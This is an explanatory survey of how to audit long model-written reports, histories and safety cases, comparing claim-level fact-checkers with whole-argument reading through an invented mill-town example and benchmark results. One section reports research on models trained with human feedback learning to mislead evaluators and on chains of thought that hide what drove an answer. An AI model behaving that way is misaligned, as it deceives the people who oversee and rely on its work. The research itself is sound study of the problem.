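# Auditing long model-written arguments that cannot be checked claim by claim

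## What makes a long argument hard to check

AI models now write many of the long documents that once took people weeks, such as research reports that combine dozens of sources, histories of places and companies, and assessments of whether a system is safe to release. The usual way to check such a document is to compare each statement with its source. This works well for a document valued for its separate facts, such as a timetable, but less well for an argument, because the conclusion depends on how the statements fit together as well as on whether each one is true.

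### An invented report on an emptied town

In an invented case, a model writes a forty-page report on why a mill town lost its people. All 200 claims in the report are cited and true. Page 4 gives the date the town's one large factory closed, March 1994. The next pages describe lost wages, empty shops and the merger of two schools. A table on page 31 gives the census counts: 12,000 residents in 1980, 5,000 in 1990 and 4,000 in 2000. The conclusion, on the last page, is that the factory's closure emptied the town.

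The conclusion that the factory's closure caused the town's population loss is wrong, because 7,000 of the 8,000 residents who left had gone by 1990, four years before the factory closed. A fact-checker who looks up every citation will find nothing to correct, and the forty-page argument never mentions the two dates together.

A *claim* is a single statement that can be true or false, such as that the factory closed in March 1994. A *warrant* is the reason, stated or not, why the evidence supports the conclusion. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of everyday argument separates a claim, the grounds for it, and the warrant that links them. In the town report, the grounds are the closure and the fall in population. The unstated warrant is roughly that people leave a town when its main employer goes. That is a sensible generalisation, but it applies here only if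 the people left after the factory closed.

A *critical step* is a step whose failure overturns the conclusion. In the town report, the order of the two dates is a critical step, but the conclusion would survive an error in the name of the factory's last owner. A *whole-argument property* is a feature that no single claim shows, such as order, omission, consistency or sufficiency of support. Pages 4 and 31 of the report are each correct, but there is a fault in the relation between them. A defender of the report could argue that people left because the factory had been laying off workers since 1980, but that is a different conclusion and needs evidence about layoffs.

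### What an auditor may want to know

An auditor may ask whether the claims are true, whether the argument supports its conclusion, and whether the conclusion is true. Auditors can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others. In the town report, the claims are true, but the argument doesn't support its conclusion, and the conclusion is false. Small changes to the story would give other combinations.

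Suppose the report had no census table, and the town really did stay full until 1994 and then empty within two years. The claims would still be true, and now the conclusion would be true too. But the lost wages and empty shops the report lists don't show when people left, so the argument still doesn't support its conclusion, and the model was right only because it guessed correctly.

Suppose instead that the model fabricated a table in which the population stayed at 12,000 until the closure and then collapsed. Anyone who accepted the table would have good reason to accept the conclusion, so the support is strong even though a central claim is false. The conclusion is false for the original town, but the same table would lead to a true conclusion about a town that did empty after its factory closed.

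An argument can also reach a false conclusion from true claims that strongly support it. A valid mathematical proof from true premises always has a true conclusion, but arguments about towns fall short of proof. If residents left in the two years after the factory closed, former residents mention the factory in interviews, and no available record suggests another cause, a report can reasonably conclude that the closure drove people away. That conclusion is still wrong if most families left because of polluted water that the county knew about and kept quiet.

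*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, discusses how a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. If the model had deleted its last page and put the chapter on the decline right after the chapter on the closure, most readers would have drawn the missing conclusion themselves. An auditor therefore has to decide what readers will conclude from the text before checking whether the text supports it.

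### Reports, histories and safety cases

A *deep research report* is a long report that a model writes after searching and combining many sources. Its conclusion depends on the central claims having support in the text and the sections agreeing with one another. The University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* points out that even one sentence may combine evidence from several sources and depend on the surrounding report for context. A single quotation may therefore not be enough to confirm it. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) examined reports that often lost in side-by-side comparisons of their logic. They found claims that were plausible in their own passages but could not all be true, smooth transitions with no inference behind them, and conclusions with missing warrants. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the difficulty for readers may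 last longer, because trained annotators agreed less about internal consistency than about any of the other seven qualities they compared.

A historical narrative explains an outcome by telling how it came about. Its conclusion depends on which events the historian selects and in what order the historian tells them. Roth (2020), in *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation*, takes Raul Hilberg's history of the destruction of the European Jews as an example. Hilberg described his material as a mosaic of small pieces, including file notes and telegrams, each commonplace on its own. A checker could confirm every telegram and still not know whether the pieces together form the deliberate administrative process that Hilberg described.

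A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its conclusion depends on whether the evidence is sufficient and how independent the pieces of evidence are. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model has no covert aims. If all ten rest on the same unproven assumption, they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent findings, even when none contains a mistake.

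### Why it matters that a model wrote the text

*A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), on the philosophy site Daily Nous, argues that an auditor may still have reason to consider who wrote an argument, even though authorship doesn't make the argument good or bad. Readers have limited time and limited ability to follow details outside their own field, so they need some evidence beyond the argument itself about what deserves their attention.

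Long model-written arguments take little effort to produce but a lot to read. A polished manuscript used to be a sign of months of work, but Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that length and good prose no longer separate strong work from weak. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) cites estimates that manuscript output rose by 24 to 89 percent after researchers adopted language models, depending on the field and the researcher. Checking has not become correspondingly easier. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that prose turns a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into a single line of text, and every reader who wants to check the argument has to rebuild the network. A reader of the town report, for example, has to notice on page 31 that a census table bears on a date from page 4.

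Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models where such an imbalance could lead. Each author has a reputation *r*, the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader who ignores a paper gets nothing. A reader who trusts it without checking gets *rV* − (1 − *r*)*D* on average, where *V* is the value of using a correct result and *D* is the damage from using a wrong one. A reader who verifies it at a cost *c*, and uses it only if it is correct, gets *rV* − *c* on average. Verifying is therefore the best choice only when *r* is between *c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*. If *V* = 1, *D* = 2 and checking costs 0.3, readers verify papers by authors whose reputations are between 0.3 and 0.85. The range narrows to between 0.6 and 0.7 at a cost of 0.6, and disappears at a cost of two thirds.

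When writing takes less effort, *c* rises because more papers compete for a fixed supply of attention. As the effort of writing approaches zero, so does the share of papers that anyone verifies, and readers believe or ignore a paper on its author's reputation alone. If this applied to a model that writes thousands of reports, people would accept or dismiss all its reports together. Kuhle proves this result for an idealised market and presents no data. The proof also implies that if new tools reduce the effort of checking by a larger proportion than the effort of writing, readers verify more authors.

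Training also pushes models to write text that looks right to readers. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This discourages mistakes that raters can see, but rewards text that appears correct when they can't see its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute infer that the surviving errors will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. An older experiment gives this mechanism some support. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared an imperfect training reward with one that rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test. Under the imperfect reward, the model learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. This effect weakened under the accurate reward, and the model's explanations in question answering became generally unconvincing,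 since nothing in the training rewarded convincing explanations.

That experiment used short answers and programs, so applying its result to forty-page reports takes some extrapolation. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many errors in current research output are still fairly easy to catch. But raters would miss a fault like the one in the town report, because each page reads well and a rater with limited time has no particular reason to turn back from the census table to page 4.

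A model's account of its own reasoning may also be unreliable, so an auditor may not be able to save time by asking the model how it reached its conclusion or by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers have tested chains of thought by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the chain of thought mentions the hint when the model has used it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged using the hint less than 20 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026), reviewing the same literature, reports that one study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although it tried only one kind of hint. The review treats faithfulness in ordinary use as a separate, wider question, on which another study also found frequent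 failures.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) suggests that training connects this problem to the previous one, because it rewards models for giving reasons that satisfy human evaluators, regardless of what happened inside the model. Long reports may have a further cause. Ma supposes that a human author holds something like a graph of the argument in mind and flattens it into prose. When an author leaves that work to an AI system, the graph may never have existed, and an auditor who asks for the reasoning behind the text will get an account composed afterwards.

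### Two positions on how much to read

One position is that such a text must be read whole. Its clearest source is the philosophy of history, where Louis Mink, whom Roth quotes and follows, held that the conclusions of a history are "seldom or never detachable" from it because the order of the narrative itself represents them. Someone who copies a conclusion from the final chapter leaves out the reasons for it. Applied to other texts, the argument is that the most serious faults are often properties of the whole argument, so someone who has read only parts of the text cannot find them. Mink was writing about histories, and a separate argument is needed to show that research reports and safety cases resemble them in this respect. *SoK* offers some support, since its literature survey found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim into its smallest parts preserves truth.

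The opposing view is that nobody needs to read the whole text if it is suitably split into parts that people or programs judge separately. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist on which several models have confirmed that the facts are accurate and the logic is consistent. Ma proposes a more elaborate "blueprint" to accompany a paper, recording its claims, evidence and assumptions as nodes in a graph, with typed links such as "supports" and "contradicts" between them. Different reviewers can then inspect different parts of the graph. Where several premises support a conclusion only jointly, a special node groups them so that nobody mistakes each premise for a sufficient reason. Ma modelled the scheme on a tool that mathematicians use to divide long proofs among many contributors. Ma concedes that research outside mathematics has no equivalent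 of a machine-checked proof, that an author can hide the real difficulty inside one large node, and that the expected saving in readers' time has not yet been tested.

Much of the disagreement is about what "suitable" means. Suppose somebody draws a blueprint of the town report straight from its prose. It contains the closure, the census counts and a link from each to the conclusion, and a reviewer who looks up the sources finds nothing wrong with them. If somebody instead starts by asking what would have to be true for the closure to be the cause, the blueprint will also contain the claim that most residents left after March 1994, with no support listed for it. If the author has marked that claim as supported, the automatic checks in Ma's prototype will flag it. A defender of full reading will say that nobody could have drawn the better blueprint without reading the whole report. A defender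 of decomposition can accept this and answer that only one person has to do it, after which every later reader can check the result piece by piece.

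## Splitting a text into claims and checking each one

*Decomposition* means splitting a text or question into smaller parts to judge separately. Its most common form in automatic fact-checking is decompose-then-verify, in which a program extracts the claims from a text, looks for evidence on each one, and reports the share that the evidence supports. Language models now do most of this work.

Min and colleagues established the basic method in 2023 with FActScore, which split model-written biographies into short statements and compared each with Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) searched Google instead. Both extracted every statement, including those that no evidence could settle. For example, from a simple explanation of why beetroot is red, SAFE extracted the claim that the pigment is like a superhero cape. VERISCORE (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracted only verifiable claims, and human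 raters preferred its lists to SAFE's 93 percent of the time. Developers now use all three as baselines for newer systems, which read longer passages and fetch whole documents. Some of the most recent systems leave most sentences unsplit.

### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose that page 5 of the invented town report contains this paragraph:

> The town's one large factory closed in March 1994. It had employed 900 people. By 1996 a third of the shops on Main Street stood empty, not counting seasonal businesses. Two schools merged that year because enrolment had fallen. It was a sad time for everyone.

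The program first selects the sentences that evidence could confirm or refute, so it drops the last one. VeriScore's instructions describe a verifiable claim as a single event or state, with any details of time, place or relation needed to identify it.

Next the program extracts *atomic claims*, each stating one fact so that a checker can judge it separately. The fourth sentence contains two, that the schools merged and that enrolment had fallen. The third step is *decontextualisation*, rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning outside its text. "It had employed 900 people" becomes a statement about a named factory in a named town, and "that year" becomes 1996.

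The program then retrieves evidence. VeriScore uses the claim as a search query and keeps up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet. In the fifth step, a model reads these results and labels the claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Researchers often merge the last two labels when they compute a score, so a true claim that is hard to look up counts against the text as much as a false one.

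The last step is to aggregate the labels. The simplest score is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims:

*P* = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

Here *S* is the number of supported claims and *N* the number of unsupported ones. A one-sentence answer can have perfect precision, so SAFE and VeriScore add a form of recall, *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), where *K* is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. They combine precision *P* and recall as F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If 198 of the town report's 200 claims are supported and *K* is 250, precision is 0.99, recall is 0.79 and F1@K is 0.88.

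VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) object in *FASTFACT* that this makes the standard depend on the models being tested, and that a model can pad its answer with trivial facts without lowering its score. They use a human count of the valid claims in each response, and lower the recall when the program finds more or fewer supported claims than that. But because the count comes from the response itself, their version no longer measures whether the response left anything out. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure omission more directly in *VeriFact* by collecting reference facts from several good answers to the same question and counting how many of them the response contains.

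### What extraction loses

A careless extractor could damage three of the five sentences on page 5.

| Sentence in the report | Extracted claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| It had employed 900 people. | It had employed 900 people. | What "it" refers to |
| By 1996 a third of the shops on Main Street stood empty, not counting seasonal businesses. | By 1996 a third of the shops on Main Street stood empty. | The qualifier |
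| Two schools merged that year because enrolment had fallen. | Two schools merged. Enrolment had fallen. | The year and the "because" |

With only a pronoun to identify the factory, the first claim can't be looked up or may be matched to the wrong factory. Losing the qualifier can make a true statement false, because a source that counts every shop will give a different share. Losing the "because" matters most in an argument. If the schools really merged to share a new building while enrolment happened to be falling, both extracted claims are true, and the checker will pass a sentence whose explanation is wrong.

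To measure these losses, Liu and colleagues had four annotators review 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from model answers. About 13 percent were incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, 51 percent had lost a condition and 38 percent contained an ambiguous term. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50 percent or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE left out the condition when it extracted the claim. The annotators also found an average of 1.2 missing links of time or cause per answer, compared with 24.5 extracted claims. These links are few, but they are often the warrants of an argument, so a count of claims understates the damage. The sample was small, with only 14 prompts.

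VeriFact adds a repair stage. Three models look for incomplete claims and missing links, and a further step then rewrites claims or adds new ones. VeriFact produced 19 percent fewer incomplete claims than the best rival method, and the repair stage reduced missing links by 37 percent.

### Claimify, DnDScore and FastFact

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which checks whether a sentence has more than one reading before splitting it into claims. If the context doesn't show which reading is meant, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside. With GPT-4o, it set aside 3.2 percent of sentences, which an auditor would then have to check by other means.

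The test used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Of the claims Claimify extracted, 99.0 percent followed from the source text, compared with 99.2 percent for VeriScore and 96.6 percent for SAFE. Claimify had a larger advantage in coverage. It correctly handled 87.9 percent of the separate pieces of information, meaning it included those that evidence could settle and left out the rest. The next-best method scored 76.9 percent, and VeriScore scored 64.7 percent.

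Claimify's gain on lost context was much smaller. Metropolitansky and Larson count missing context as a fault only if it affects the fact-check. Suppose a text says that John Smith defended government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor returns "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may find that he opposes regulation of healthcare, and the checker will then reject a claim that was true in context. To detect such cases, they wrote the fullest possible version of each claim and compared the evidence and verdicts for the two versions. With Google as the search engine, Claimify's results were acceptable 80.6 percent of the time, against about 78 percent for the other methods. Removing the ambiguity stage did not significantly change this figure. Claimify may also fail to notice that a date is missing. "The unemployment rate decreased in California"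 contains no ambiguous phrase, so it can pass without a year. That is a serious gap for a text like the town report, where the fault lies in the order of two dates.

Adding context to a claim can make the checker test the wrong part of it. In an example from Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), *DNDSCORE*, "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", and the checker tests the decade instead of the profession. DnDScore therefore gives the checker both versions, the short one to judge and the long one as background. On model-written biographies, this changed 17 percent of the verdicts compared with checking the short claims alone, nearly all from false to true, and raised the average score from 35.9 to 51.6 percent. Wanner and colleagues didn't compare the new verdicts with human labels, so the higher score may not be more accurate. The method did help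 in one of their examples, where an added phrase gave a Mexican wrestler the wrong real name but DnDScore still passed the true claim that he had begun his wrestling career.

FastFact extracts claims from chunks of many sentences. It lets the model settle a claim from memory if its confidence is above a threshold. For the other claims, it fetches whole web pages, which average about 7,050 words, compared with 24 for the usual search snippet. One test claim was that the smartphone market grew 27 percent annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets were too fragmentary to settle it, but FastFact found a table of yearly sales and rejected the claim because growth had varied between 14 and 59 percent. The verdict was right, since the same figures compound to about 37 percent a year over the five years, but FastFact's reason was weak, because yearly growth can vary around a correct average.

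FastFact agreed with human annotators on 92.9 percent of the labels that affect the score, and its average score was 0.780 against the annotators' 0.792. But the annotators were correcting FastFact's own output, which probably raised agreement. The averages are also close partly because FastFact scored biographies 0.16 too high and long open-ended answers 0.11 too low, and these errors offset each other.

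### Whether finer splitting helps

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into one claim for each state, and then into trivial claims such as "California exists". They left atomicity out of their criteria for a good claim because earlier studies found that it doesn't consistently improve fact-checking.

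Splitting too finely can also distort the score. Song and colleagues show SAFE splitting one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the statement is true, it counts four times. Wan and colleagues varied the number of sentences that FastFact read at once, and the number of extracted claims was closest to the human count when it read 28 sentences or more, up to the entire response. This suggests that reading more text reduces duplication, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are more accurate.

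A more direct test is *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which starts from whole sentences and splits only the complicated ones. The program draws a graph of each sentence, with the people, places and things it mentions as points, and a line between any two that the sentence explicitly connects. If the graph is in one piece and no two points are more than three lines apart, the program checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each connection, rewrites the uncertain ones as fuller claims, and searches again. Across five underlying models, ElementCheck had the best average score among the systems compared, which included VeriScore and FastFact. Those systems also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the result to splitting alone.

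The recent evidence therefore supports splitting a sentence only when necessary. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) also checks whole sentences, to avoid the errors that extracting claims introduces. This locates each error less precisely, because one unsupported detail makes the entire sentence count as unsupported.

*FactReasoner* (2025) keeps the atomic claims but assesses them together. It builds a probabilistic model of the logical relations between the claims and the retrieved passages, and uses it to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The paper reports a significant improvement over earlier methods. The method still doesn't assess whether the claims support a conclusion.

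### Results on deep research reports

Many evaluations of deep research reports check only whether each cited source supports the claim attached to it. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim-source pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. If a claim cites several sources, it scores each one separately. That could penalise the statement that the invented town lost 7,000 residents between 1980 and 1990, since neither census would fully support it alone. *CompareDR* (2026) allows sources to support a claim jointly. It instructs the checker to preserve dates, denominators and qualifications, and to judge the citation and the fact separately. The separate verdict on the fact is needed because, as *DeepResearchEval* (2026) notes, a cited source can support a false claim, and citation checks skip uncited claims.

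Huang and colleagues tested how well several checkers verify claims against the wider literature, using 621 claims from 15 reports. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, VeriScore labelled 52.5 percent correctly, SAFE 55.9 percent, and the best of the older pipelines 58.5 percent. About six in ten claims were supported, so a program that approved everything would have done about as well. The older checkers mostly failed by rejecting true claims. SAFE recognised only 41 percent of the supported claims, because evidence in research papers is often spread across a document and a snippet rarely contains it.

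DeepFact-Eval, the checker that Huang and colleagues built, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents and asks follow-up questions about each. It reached 83.4 percent with GPT-4.1 and 87.2 percent with GPT-5. Part of this lead may exist because experts revised the benchmark's labels after seeing objections from earlier agents, including DeepFact-Eval itself. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can tune a benchmark to the systems involved. But DeepFact-Eval also agreed with 84.6 percent of the labels on an older set of scientific claims that it had no part in making.

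Checking claims is worthwhile at this level of reliability. Excluding errors the researchers had planted, 27 percent of the test claims were unsupported. The researchers deliberately sampled important and risky claims, so the rate for a whole report is probably lower. A claim-level checker can catch an invented statistic or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, and point to the sentence where the error occurs.

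It can also help specialists. Without it, they correctly judged only 60.8 percent of a hidden set of test claims, most of which had been subtly altered to be wrong. After three rounds of reviewing the agents' verdicts and evidence, they reached 90.9 percent. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the same claims a second and third time. But specialists who had been right usually kept their answer when the agent was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

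Automatic checking also scales better than expert reading. DeepFact-Eval costs about $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces the report's cost to about $42 but lowers accuracy to 76.3 percent. Simpler checks are much cheaper. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to extract and check all the claims in a response in a single pass, because older pipelines could take more than 100 seconds per response.

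### What a score of 99 percent means

Suppose each of the 200 claims in a report has a 99 percent chance of being true. The expected number of false claims is 200 × 0.01 = 2. If errors are independent, the chance that every claim is true is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

Errors in a report are often not independent, because many claims may come from the same source. Suppose the 200 claims came in ten groups of 20, and each group had a 99 percent chance of being entirely true and was otherwise entirely false. The chance that all 200 were true would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. The expected number of errors would still be two, but errors would occur in groups of 20. The same average can therefore describe a report with a few unrelated errors or one with a small chance that a bad source makes 20 claims false.

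A measured score also includes the checker's own mistakes. DeepFact-Eval recognised about 88 percent of the supported claims in its test. At that rate, in a report with 198 true claims and two false ones, it would wrongly flag about 23 of the true claims. An auditor would have to look through all of these to find the two real errors, which the checker might not have flagged.

The score also doesn't show whether an error falls on a critical step. If five of the 200 claims are critical and every claim is equally likely to be wrong, there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one of the five is false. The real chance is probably higher, because critical claims are often the author's own syntheses of several sources, which are harder to get right and to check than a date or a name.

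The philosopher David Makinson described a related puzzle in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). An author has good reason to believe each claim in a new book, but also to believe that the book contains a mistake, because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books. Each belief is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

One common response is to treat belief as a matter of degree. An author can consistently be 99 percent confident in each of 200 claims and, if errors are independent, 87 percent confident that at least one is false. The drawback is that an author can have good reason to believe each claim without having good reason to believe them all together. Long arguments depend on believing many claims together, and the same difficulty arises when people combine their confidence in the parts of a safety case.

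The difficulty is less severe if the conclusion depends on only a few claims. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of each claim's chance of being false, whether or not the errors are independent. A conclusion that follows strictly from five claims, each 99 percent likely, is therefore at least 95 percent likely. For 200 such claims, the sum is 200 percent, so the rule gives no useful lower limit on how likely the conclusion is.

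An auditor therefore needs to know which claims the conclusion depends on. A claim tree would record this by placing the supporting claims beneath each conclusion, but a list of claims and labels does not. The list also omits anything the text leaves unstated, such as the town report's assumption about when people left.

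## How true statements can support a false account

A false account made entirely of true statements will pass any checker that judges each statement separately. The fault may come from the order of the statements, something the text leaves out, confusion between two people or things, or a link that readers add. A long sentence can also pass because its main part is true. An auditor can find some of these faults by comparing statements within the text, but needs outside knowledge to find others.

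### Six mechanisms

Reordering events changes what seems to have caused what. Suppose a bank's share price collapsed on Monday and its director resigned on Tuesday. If an account gives no dates and mentions the resignation first, the resignation will seem to have caused the collapse.

Omission gives readers a one-sided selection of the facts. Suppose a review describes four trials in which a drug worked but omits six others in which it had no effect. Everything in the review is true, but readers will overestimate the drug. Models also have trouble explaining this kind of fault. *RCMN* (2026) reports tests in which models saw only a public message's claim and context. The models could often tell how readers would interpret the message and what its sender intended, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information or outside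 evidence.

A text that merges facts about different people describes someone who doesn't exist. Suppose one Ann Reed is a surgeon and another went to prison for fraud. If a text says "Ann Reed trained as a surgeon. She went to prison in 2009," each sentence matches a real record. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) introduced a version of FActScore for such cases, which groups the facts a reader would take to be about one person and requires a single person's record to support the whole group.

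Readers also supply links that a text never states. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers assume that the fight came first, and often that it led to the decision. If John decided before the fight, the sentence misleads them even though both halves are true. "If" can have a similar effect. Readers told that tariffs will rise if interest rates don't fall will usually infer that a fall in rates would prevent the increase. But if tariffs are certain to rise anyway, the statement is still true in formal logic, so a checker that uses formal logic will approve it.

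A true statement can also mislead when it doesn't apply to the question. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models true but out-of-scope context for questions that they had answered correctly without any. On average, the context led them to a particular wrong answer 29 percent of the time. One model chose that answer 73 percent of the time, while the other five averaged 21 percent. False context that fit the question misled the models far more often, 75 percent of the time, but a fact-checker would have no reason to remove the true context.

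The last mechanism is a compound claim in which the evidence supports the prominent part but contradicts a minor one. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast cancer trial open only to Japanese women with tumours of a certain type and size. A summary gives the correct tumour type and size but adds that women of any ethnic background can enrol. The summary is false, but a checker that stops at the tumour criteria will count it as true.

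### Testing checkers on reordered events

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a test of the first mechanism. It has 1,303 items, 637 based on books and 666 on television scripts. Each item contains a source text (about 4,200 words on average), a correct summary (about 260 words on average) and four false summaries. The false summaries describe the same events as the correct one but in a different order, so they contain no invented events for a checker to find.

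The four false summaries differ in how thoroughly they shuffle the events. An inversion is a pair of events that the summary puts in the opposite order from the source. Since *n* events form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, the proportion of pairs reversed is

*D* = *I* / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

where *I* is the number of inversions. Suppose that five events in the mill town happened in this order:

1. A new road bypasses the town.
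2. Most residents leave.
3. The cinema closes.
4. The factory closes.
5. Two schools merge.

A false history moves the factory's closure to the beginning, which gives the order 4, 1, 2, 3, 5. The closure now comes before three events that it actually followed, so *I* = 3. Five events form ten pairs, so *D* = 0.3. A complete reversal would give *D* = 1, but most readers who knew anything about the town would notice it. Moving only the closure still gives the town's decline a false cause. The levels of MontageLie run from easy to extreme, and the hardest summaries reverse the smallest proportion of pairs.

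Each checker scored how well a summary matched its source. Zheng and colleagues then calculated each checker's AUC-ROC, the probability that it scores a correct summary higher than a false one. A checker that guesses will get 50 percent, and one that always scores the correct summary higher will get 100 percent.

FActScore averaged 50.45 percent, no better than chance. GPT-4o mini, the best of the judges that read the whole summary, averaged 64.23 percent. FActScore used the same model, so its lower score came from the method. Checkers that worked sentence by sentence fell in between, scoring at most 56.63 percent.

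The benchmark also contains versions of each summary retold with devices such as flashbacks, which change the order of telling but keep the order of events. Scores for these were very similar to scores for the originals, so unusual storytelling alone doesn't explain the checkers' objections. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 50 items and found that at least 94 percent of the false summaries met each quality criterion, such as reading smoothly and keeping the events intact. But a model wrote all the false summaries, so their errors may differ from those in real reports.

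The judges were small models or dated from early 2025 or before, so current models may do much better than 64 percent when they read a whole summary. A better model is less likely to change FActScore's result, because FActScore scores each claim separately, and "the factory closed" is true whichever order the summary puts events in.

### Adding a check of event order

In the same paper, Zheng and colleagues introduced DoveScore, which keeps the splitting but adds a check of order. It first separates events from descriptive facts, such as that the factory was made of brick, which stay true wherever they appear. It then checks every fact against the source. Finally, it lists the confirmed events twice, once in the order the source gives and once in the order the summary gives, and compares the lists. The score is

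DoveScore = *α* × *S*ₑ × (1 − *D*) + (1 − *α*) × *S*_d

where *S*ₑ is the proportion of events that are correct, *S*_d is the same for descriptive facts, and *α* is the proportion of all facts that are events.

| Checker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole summary | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
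| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

All three checkers used GPT-4o mini. DoveScore scored almost 15 points higher than FActScore, but only one point higher than asking the model to judge the whole summary, and it did slightly worse than that whole-summary check on the extreme items.

The formula suggests why. If the false history of the town has five events and five descriptive facts, all correct, its DoveScore is 0.5 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85. A history that kept the right order but got one event wrong would score 0.90. The scores are close, even though the false history reverses the order its explanation depends on. An auditor would learn more from a list of the reversed pairs than from the score. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) makes a broader objection to methods of this kind. Adding a score for order still leaves a list of separate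 facts, which can't represent how the facts belong together or how fully they cover a subject.

### Claims with one contradicted part

*When Verification Fails* uses newer models and treats a claim as a set of constraints, each of which the evidence may support or contradict. A strict checker accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every constraint. A checker that takes a shortcut accepts the claim if the evidence supports the most prominent constraint.

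Liu, Rao and colleagues call a claim *compositionally infeasible* if one piece of evidence supports its most prominent constraint but the evidence contradicts another. The contradiction may appear only when the checker combines two or more pieces of evidence. Ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish a checker that tests every constraint from one that tests only the most prominent, because their false claims usually have a mistake in the most prominent place, such as a changed number.

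The researchers took true and false claims from three benchmarks, which cover reports of clinical trials, tables from research papers, and charts. They used GPT-5-mini to write new false claims with a less prominent mistake, and kept about 200 for each kind of evidence. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model rejected, with ordinary false claims first in each pair and compositionally infeasible ones second.

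| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.1 → 73.4 | 81.0 → 67.0 | 59.2 → 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 → 82.3 | 91.5 → 83.5 | 90.6 → 76.1 |
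| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 90.5 → 87.5 | 91.1 → 85.9 |

Every model did worse on the compositionally infeasible claims. The drops of two or three points on tables are within the paper's margin of error, but most of the others are well outside it. GPT-5.4's scores generally dropped the least, so newer models may be less prone to the shortcut.

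The more robust models also rejected more true claims. GPT-5.4 accepted only 55.9 percent of the true claims about charts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 52.6 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for Gemini 3.0 Flash. A model that rejects nearly half of the true claims will catch more of the false ones without necessarily reasoning better. When the researchers told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supported all of it, the model behaved more like Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejecting more compositionally infeasible claims but also more true ones.

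In the strictest condition, Gemini 3.0 Flash had to break each claim into its smallest parts and find support for every part. It was still less accurate on compositionally infeasible claims than on ordinary false claims.

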